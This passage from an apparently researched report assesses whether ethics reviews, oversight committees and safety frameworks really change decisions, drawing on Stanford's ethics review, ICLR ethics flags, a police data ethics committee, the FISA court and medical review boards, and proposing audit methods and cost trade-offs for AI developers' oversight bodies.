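Three reviews of AI projects bear more directly on whether an oversight body changes decisions. One held back research money, another could influence whether a conference published a paper, and the third advised a police force.

Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review covers the risks to society that ordinary research ethics boards leave out. Researchers who apply to one of the university's AI funding programmes must describe the harm their project could do and what they will do about it. A panel of professors from fields such as philosophy, medicine and computer science reviews the projects that the programme wants to fund. The programme releases no money until the review is complete, but it still makes the final decision.

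Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, described the panel's first year, in which it reviewed 41 proposals. It asked for a further response from all six of the large projects and ten of the 35 small ones, and eventually supported every proposal. Some researchers made specific commitments. After the panel asked whether schools might use AI tutors to replace staff, the team building them agreed to design them on the assumption that a teacher would be in the room. Another team was developing a way to detect stress at work, which an oppressive employer could misuse. That team promised to explain its privacy protections in every paper, which affects its publications more than the technology itself.

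Researchers from 23 of the small projects answered a survey, and 58% said the review had influenced their project's design. The interviews suggest a smaller effect. Only four of the 16 researchers interviewed could name a concrete change they had made, and two of those described significant changes. One team was considering making privacy its main research question. Six other researchers were too early in their projects to name a change but expected the review to influence their work. One already had the data and so could not act on the panel's comments about data collection.

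Participants reported these changes themselves, and nobody compared the finished research with the original plans. The researchers who ran the review also wrote the study, although outsiders conducted the interviews. The study had no record of what participants would have done without the review, and a few of them had applied partly because they liked the idea of an ethics review.

Some of the review's influence may have come before the panel read anything. One engineer said that knowing about the panel had led the team to spend two hours "coming up with bad ways of using this technology". Among researchers whom the panel asked to respond further, 67% said the review had influenced their design, not much more than the 58% overall. Much of the influence may therefore have come from writing the statement and reading the first comments. Counting only the projects the panel sent back would leave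 out that effect.

In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) studied documents rather than opinions. Reviewers for the International Conference on Learning Representations, a major AI conference, can flag papers for ethical concerns, and the conference publishes rejected papers with their reviews. The researchers found 1,857 flagged papers that were rejected or withdrawn, traced 446 of them to a later public version, and compared the two versions of each by hand.

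| Change related to the ethical concern | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None visible | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly in how the authors described or discussed the work | 153 | 34% |
| In the methods, the procedures or both | 76 | 17% |

The last group included teams that removed information identifying people, obtained consent or added safety tests. A closer reading of 25 cases suggests why so few teams did this. Authors often promised changes while reviewers could still raise a paper's score, then left them out of the next version, which new reviewers would judge. Usually only one of the three to five reviewers raised the concern, so authors could treat it as a personal opinion. In the formula's terms, the reviewers saw a fault and objected, but the objection did not hold once they lost their influence.

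The 17% figure could understate the flags' effect, since the study leaves out projects that authors abandoned because of a flag, and flagged papers that the conference accepted, whose authors may have made changes to get in. It could also be too high, because some of the 76 teams might have improved their methods anyway. Some of the flags were presumably mistaken, and in those cases leaving the research alone was the right response.

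Stanford's 58% counts people who felt some influence, while the conference's 17% counts visible changes to the research, so the figures do not show that reviewing projects early works three times as well. Four of Stanford's 16 interviewees (25%) named a concrete change, which is much closer to the conference's figure. There are still good reasons to expect more from early review, since a team can change a plan more easily than a finished experiment, but these two studies do not prove that it works better.

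West Midlands Police in England has had a data ethics committee since 2019. The committee advises the force and the elected commissioner who oversees the force, and publishes its advice. In July 2020 it unanimously opposed further work on a model meant to predict who would commit serious violence with a gun or knife. The developers had already found a coding error that made the model look much more accurate than it was, and they stopped work on it in that form.

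Both the advice and the halt are on the public record, which makes this stronger evidence than a participant's memory. The committee's effect is less clear, because the model did not work and the developers might have abandoned it anyway. One case also cannot show how often the force's projects change. A researcher could count the committee's objections and requests in its published minutes, but would also need to see what the force later built or bought. Marion Oswald, a legal scholar who wrote about the committee's work in *A three-pillar approach* (2022), was also its chair. She therefore knew the committee unusually well, but had the same personal interest in it that Zico Kolter had in OpenAI's committee when he testified about it.

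### How common the structures are

Two other studies count structures without testing their effects. Frimpong and colleagues asked 351 organisations in various sectors and regions who was formally responsible for governing AI. Where such roles existed, they were usually below executive level and lacked sufficient authority, and their resources varied widely. The researchers sorted the organisations by similarity into four groups, which they called governance absence, symbolic governance, operational governance and institutionalised governance. The groups differed mainly in how well the roles fitted into the rest of the organisation.

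The survey suggests that many people with AI governance titles would struggle to stop a project. It does not show that their organisations make worse decisions, and the researchers left the link with outcomes to future work. The label "symbolic" describes an organisation's structure, so an organisation with that label might still have a persuasive junior official who changes many decisions.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored the safety frameworks of twelve AI developers against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best commitment any developer had made on each criterion would have scored 54%.

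Independent oversight was especially weak. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero for involving internal audit. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero, and only Anthropic, which scored 75%, described such a role in detail. The median score for risk governance overall was 20%, but a company that matched the best existing commitments would have scored 75%. That gap was larger than in any other area, perhaps because companies can copy governance from other industries, whereas methods for measuring the dangers of AI are still new.

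These scores measure what companies promised in one document, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. A company can have auditors, as large listed technology companies generally do, and still score zero for internal audit if its framework gives them no role. A company could also score well by promising an audit that nobody carries out, or one that misses the danger, which are the two kinds of decoupling. The scores for two leading developers are already dated, because Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and OpenAI published a second framework in May.

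### What the evidence supports for AI developers

Nobody has shown that developers with higher scores have fewer accidents, and the usual statistical methods may never be able to. Suppose six developers have strong oversight bodies and six have weak ones, and that strong oversight halves the yearly chance of a serious incident from 20% to 10%. To have a good chance of detecting even this large effect, researchers would need about 200 company-years of data for each group, which would take six companies 33 years. The companies and their models would change greatly in that time. Studies of AI oversight will therefore have to measure more frequent events, such as near misses and changes to individual projects.

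The findings from banks may be too optimistic for AI. When a bank takes a reckless risk, its shareholders lose money, so even a bank that cares only about its shareholders has reasons to listen to its risk officer, but much of the harm from a dangerous AI model would fall on people outside the company. Banks also have supervisors who can examine their books and punish them, which strengthens the position of anyone inside who objects. The findings could be too pessimistic for a different reason. The Dodd-Frank rules added committees to banks that already had capital requirements and years of experience in managing risk. A developer that starts with much less could gain more from its first serious oversight body.

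The studies still support some features more than others. There is little evidence that merely creating a committee or job title reduces risk, especially when the law requires it. The evidence is better for giving overseers high rank and relevant experience, although selection could explain part of that result. The most careful evidence is for assigning responsibility to a specific person or group, but it comes from a field where success was easy to count.

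A developer that already has a committee would therefore probably gain more by giving it members who understand the models and a senior executive who answers for its results than by creating a second one. It should also check that project teams keep their promises, because conference authors often dropped their concessions once the reviewers who had asked for them were no longer involved.

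## How to test whether a given body constrains decisions, and at what cost

A developer that wants to test its own oversight committee has to look at individual decisions, because accidents are too rare to show whether the committee has an effect. Refusals are the easiest effect to count, but a committee that never refuses anything may be approving proposals without scrutiny, or it may deter staff so strongly that they never propose anything it would refuse.

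### Reading a low refusal rate

The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court decides in secret whether the government may carry out surveillance for foreign intelligence. Its approval rate of over 99%, often cited in press reports, covered only final applications, as its presiding judge explained in *October 11, 2013 letter to Ranking Member Grassley* (Walton, 2013). The government normally has to send a draft at least a week earlier. A court lawyer looks for weaknesses in the draft and tells the government which way the judge is leaning. The government can then add evidence, ask for less or drop the request. In a three-month count, the court's questions or actions led to substantive changes in 24.4% of matters.

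The two ways of counting still give very different results. The Department of Justice (2026) reported that in 2025 the court approved all 250 final applications for electronic surveillance and modified only eight. A separate count, which starts from the drafts and includes physical searches, covers 257 applications. The court granted 157 as proposed, modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied three in full. It therefore changed or refused 3% of applications by the first count and 39% by the second.

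The higher figure could overstate the court's influence. Walton admitted that it can be a "judgment call" whether the court alone caused a change. An applicant that expects cuts can also ask for more than it needs.

An AI oversight body can produce similar figures if it keeps the first draft of every proposal. Several other signs help distinguish a respected body from a rubber stamp.

| Sign | Respected body | Rubber stamp | How it can mislead |
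|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts | Teams add tests or narrow the use before they submit | First and final versions match | Teams may pad drafts with things they expect to lose |
| Withdrawn proposals | Teams drop plans after hearing members' questions | Withdrawals have nothing to do with review | A team may have run out of money |
| Conditions | Teams meet them on time and somebody checks | Deadlines pass without consequences | Members may set only easy conditions |
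| Overrides | Rare, with written reasons | None, because members never object | Managers may override members informally |
| Decisions that skipped review | Few, and mostly minor | Many, including important ones | The body's own list of cases will not include them |
| Planted test cases | Members find the flaw | Members approve the plan | A few cases give only a rough success rate |

A committee can deter teams from proposing risky projects without ever refusing one. Its files won't contain a record of this, but an organisation can look for the effect when the review rules change. If a company exempts small projects from review and teams then start proposing riskier small projects, the review was probably holding them back.

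### Which link to strengthen

The four-link formula helps show where a body is losing its influence. Suppose an organisation makes 20 decisions a year that it ought to change. Each has a 0.9 chance of reaching the oversight body. If it does, members have a 0.6 chance of seeing the fault and, if they see it, a 0.7 chance of objecting. An objection has a 0.8 chance of holding. These numbers are illustrative, as no study has measured all four for an AI oversight body.

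| Improvement | Calculation | Decisions changed per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 | 6.0 |
| Every objection holds | 20 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 1.0 | 7.6 |
| Members see 90% of faults | 20 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 | 9.1 |

An unbreakable veto changes one or two additional decisions a year, and better detection changes three. Perfecting a link with probability p multiplies the total number of changed decisions by 1/p, so the link with the lowest probability has the most room for improvement. Here, perfecting detection multiplies the total by 1.67, and perfecting the veto multiplies it by 1.25. Cost matters too, since an organisation can strengthen a veto by amending a charter, while better detection may require new staff.

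### Estimating the links from past decisions

An auditor can estimate the four links from a sample of past decisions. The sample should come from records that the oversight body did not compile, such as release logs and invoices, or it will miss decisions that skipped review. Suppose the auditor draws 200 decisions at random, and independent experts, given only the information available at the time, conclude that the organisation should have changed 40 of them. The auditor then follows those 40 through the process.

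| Link | Where to look | Count | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The decision reached the body | The body's register of cases | 36 of 40 | 0.90 |
| Members saw the fault | Their notes and questions; confidential interviews | 22 of 36 | 0.61 |
| They objected | Minutes, letters and conditions | 15 of 22 | 0.68 |
| The objection held | What the organisation actually built or released | 12 of 15 | 0.80 |

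The body changed 12 of the 40 decisions, or 30%. The later estimates are rough because few cases get that far. With 12 successes in 15, the true rate could plausibly be from 52% to 96%. The experts may also disagree about which decisions were bad, so each should judge the cases independently before they compare answers.

Detection is the hardest link to observe, because the minutes look the same whether a member missed a fault or saw it and kept quiet. The difference matters because a member who missed the fault needs better information or more expertise, while one who kept quiet needs protection. The surveillance court keeps its lawyers' written analyses and the judges' notes, which would let an auditor with access compare what the lawyers and judges noticed with what the court did. An AI committee could make the same comparison possible by asking members to write down their concerns before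 each meeting.

Planted test cases measure detection more directly, because the tester knows what the flaw is. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, used them to test the review boards that approve medical research. For GAO's *Human Subjects Research* (2009), investigators invented a medical device and companies, and supported them with counterfeit documents. Two boards rejected the fake study and a third, Coast IRB, approved it unanimously. According to Medical Device Daily, the congressman leading the inquiry said nobody at Coast had reviewed the nonexistent data cited in the proposal. Coast later announced that it would close, according to Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting*.

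One approval exposed a serious failure at Coast, but three boards are too few to estimate how often such boards fail. Even with ten planted flaws, a committee that found six could have a true detection rate anywhere from 26% to 88%. An AI developer running such a test would need someone outside the committee who knows about it and can stop the fake project.

An auditor should also check whether the information members received was true. FBI agents who apply to the surveillance court must keep a file with a document supporting each factual claim. *Management Advisory Memorandum for the Director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation* (Horowitz, 2020) describes the Justice Department inspector general's audit of 29 applications. The FBI could not produce four of the files. In each of the other 25 cases, the auditors found claims that the file contradicted or did not clearly support, with an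 average of about 20 problems per application.

The FBI and the department already ran their own accuracy reviews, but they told field offices in advance which applications they would check, which gave staff time to find missing documents. Those reviews found about 390 problems in 42 applications, or roughly nine each. That figure isn't exactly comparable with Horowitz's, because his auditors counted a claim as unsupported if the document was missing from the file, even if it existed elsewhere. Still, it would be wise for an auditor of an AI oversight body to choose cases without notice and copy the files before anyone can change them.

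The number of errors can also overstate the damage. Horowitz did not judge whether the errors mattered. The Department of Justice's *Statement of Assistant Attorney General for National Security John C. Demers* reports that the department later examined the same 29 applications and found only two material errors, neither of which invalidated the court's authorisation. The department was reviewing its own work, so this finding is not conclusive. But an auditor needs to ask whether the oversight body would have decided differently without each error.

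### What strong oversight costs

An oversight body can pass all of these tests and still do more harm than good if it delays useful work for too little benefit. Researchers have made this complaint about medical review boards for decades.

Some of the complaints concern inconsistency. Patel, Stevens and Puga (2013), in *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval*, followed a low-risk study of healthcare improvement through the boards of 14 institutions. Twelve boards used a fast procedure and two took the study to a full meeting. Eleven required participants' documented consent. The boards took an average of 14 days to approve the study, but the local researchers had needed 45 days to submit it, perhaps because the rules were unclear. Measuring only the time a committee spends on a case would miss most of that delay.

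Other delays are much longer. Pearce (2026), in *Responses to Commentaries on “Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It”*, cites a large multi-site study in which the median time from the first planning call to a central board's approval was 216 days. Pearce argues that such delays cause more deaths than the boards prevent. By Pearce's account, Min-Fu Tsan, who defends the boards, replied that no data showed that they delay trials, and that a 2018 rule requiring a single board for many multi-site studies had removed the old duplication. Pearce is more convincing about delay, although the 216 days include preparation as well as review. The claim about deaths is much harder to establish, because it requires an estimate of how many people the boards protected from studies that researchers never ran.

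A committee can also become cautious to protect the institution. Its members get the blame if it approves something harmful, but when it delays something useful, the people who would have benefited rarely find out. *Lessons learned from a multi-centre implementation of an artificial intelligence algorithm* describes an attempt to introduce spinal fracture detection software at five British hospitals. Each hospital had only one person handling information governance, often with no holiday cover. At one of them, it took 12 months of correspondence to settle how the project's research and clinical work fitted together. Staff there then raised concerns about indemnity and procurement that no other hospital had raised, and the hospital withdrew. Asking who pays if the software misses a fracture is reasonable, but the other four hospitals went ahead with it.

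Queues add to the delay. Caligiuri, Allen and colleagues (2017), in *A multisite study of performance drivers among institutional review boards*, studied 807 clinical trials at five University of California campuses and identified high workload as one influence on approval times. The staff who run ethics committees in Tanzania told the researchers behind *Exploring the operational challenges of navigating ethical oversight* that AI projects were adding to their backlogs. A queue can become long even when a committee has enough capacity. If cases arrive at random and take varying amounts of time, the average time from submission to decision is

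1 / (capacity − arrivals)

If a committee can handle ten cases a month and receives eight, each case takes half a month on average. If it receives nine, each case takes a month, and if it receives nine and a half, each takes two.

Delays grow when a project has to pass several committees in a row. Stanford Law School's *A Paralysis Prescription* (2026) criticises a governance scheme with a separate AI committee, ethics board, technology assessment and post-launch review, among other bodies, because nobody in it has both the authority and the incentive to say yes. If a project has to pass four committees that each meet monthly, it will spend about two months waiting for meetings, even if every committee approves it the first time they consider it. With quarterly meetings, the wait is about six months. These estimates are based only on meeting schedules, and the article does not measure how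 long real projects take.

EconoTimes' *AI Governance Reviews Slow Projects as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* (2026) reports a survey of 1,200 business leaders by Sapio Research and OneTrust, which sells governance software. Of those surveyed, 96% said governance requirements had slowed or complicated at least one AI project in the past year. Some of those projects may have slowed because a review found a serious fault, so the figure doesn't measure needless delay.

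More worryingly, some work moves outside the oversight process. In the same survey, 33% said employees had used unapproved AI because approved tools or processes were not available quickly enough. In an EY survey of 202 senior AI executives, 98% had formal governance policies, but 47% knew that their organisation had bypassed its process to deploy AI faster (also reported in Gonzalez, *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance*, 2026). In an earlier EY poll of technology companies, 52% of AI projects run by individual departments had no formal approval or oversight (EY, *Autonomous AI adoption surges at tech companies as oversight falls behind*, 2026). The surveys differ in their respondents and questions, and they rely on executives' impressions.

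Under this formula, such evasion can cancel the benefit of a better review. Suppose a committee introduces a slow, thorough review that raises detection from 0.6 to 0.9, and frustrated teams respond by referring only 60% of their bad decisions instead of 90%. The share of bad decisions that are both referred and detected would stay at 0.54, while every good project the committee reviewed would take longer.

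### Sorting, deadlines and appeals

Defenders of strong oversight can reply that an organisation can remove much of the delay without weakening the body. The first step is to sort projects by risk. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research‐Part 4* describes a three-stage review that becomes stricter as an AI system gains influence over patients' care. A team only training a model on old, de-identified records usually qualifies for a light review or an exemption, but it has to apply again before moving to the next stage.

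Van der Meulen, Jewer and Levallet (2026) argue that company staff now adopt generative AI faster than any central office can review it. They propose "minimum viable governance", meaning just enough control to manage the risk while people can still pursue new opportunities. It is hard to know how much control is enough, but a committee could find out by giving a full review to a random tenth of the low-risk cases that would normally get a lighter one. If the full reviews keep finding serious faults, the lighter review is not strict enough.

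A fast track also needs staff. *Decision Letters from a Kyrgyz Research Ethics Committee (2018–2022)* found that before the pandemic, one committee's expedited reviews took a median of 15.5 working days, compared with 9.5 for its regular reviews. During the pandemic, expedited reviews were faster.

A deadline makes it easier to see when an oversight body is causing delay. Sahoo and colleagues suggest that a committee with a veto should decide within 30 days, and expect review to add 30 to 60 days to research that takes years. They offer no data for that estimate, but there is evidence that slow committees can become faster. At one institution, a committee took a median of 53 days to approve a common type of drug trial, significantly longer than the institution's other committees. *Systems approach to assessing and improving local human research Institutional Review Board* attributes the delay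 to a scientific review that repeated regulators' work. After the committee's chair received training and figures on each committee's performance, it became as fast as the rest. Pearce cites another project that cut review times from 63 days to 18.8. These examples weaken the case for abolishing review, because the time savings did not come from removing the power to refuse.

Appeals deal with mistaken refusals. Sahoo and colleagues would let researchers appeal to a separate board that includes outside experts, and would have the original committee revisit each veto every year. Appeal results would also give an auditor some evidence about bad objections, which the four-link formula leaves out, but the sample would be biased because teams tend to appeal only when they expect to win.

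### When a delay is worth its cost

Members who find a possible danger still have to decide whether it justifies holding up a project. A simple stopping rule compares the expected harm with the cost of delay:

stop if p × L > C

where p is the probability of harm, L is the size of the loss and C is the cost of the delay. Suppose a release has a 2% chance of causing a $500 million loss, and delaying it would cost $8 million. The expected loss is $10 million, so the committee should stop the release. The break-even probability is 8/500, or 1.6%.

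This version assumes that the delay eliminates the risk. If the delay would only halve the risk, it would save an expected $5 million at a cost of $8 million, and the committee should let the release go ahead or look for a better remedy. So the members need to know what the team will do with the time.

The rule is unreliable when nobody knows the probability. The committee should allow the release at 1% and stop it at 3%, but few people could tell those risks apart for an accident that has never happened. Even 100 similar releases without an accident would be consistent with a risk of almost 3% each. Whoever supplies the estimate can therefore decide the outcome, and that person often works for the team that wants to launch. If the plausible range runs from 0.5% to 5%, the committee would do better to ask for a short test that could narrow it, as OpenAI's safety committee has apparently done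 by requesting data. If no test can narrow the range and the harm would be irreversible, the safer default is to wait.

It also fails when other people bear the harm. If the company expects to pay only a tenth of the $500 million, its own expected loss is $1 million, so it has no financial reason to accept an $8 million delay. The public would still face the full $10 million expected loss. An oversight body meant to protect the public should count all of the harm. If its charter requires members to protect the company, they will reach the wrong answer even if they calculate correctly.

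Delaying a release can also harm people outside the company. If the release is a diagnostic tool that would find tumours earlier, the $8 million in lost revenue doesn't include the harm to patients who have to wait for it. Counting that harm could justify releasing the tool despite the 2% risk. The committee should therefore ask someone with no stake in the launch to estimate how much harm releasing and delaying would each do to people outside the company.
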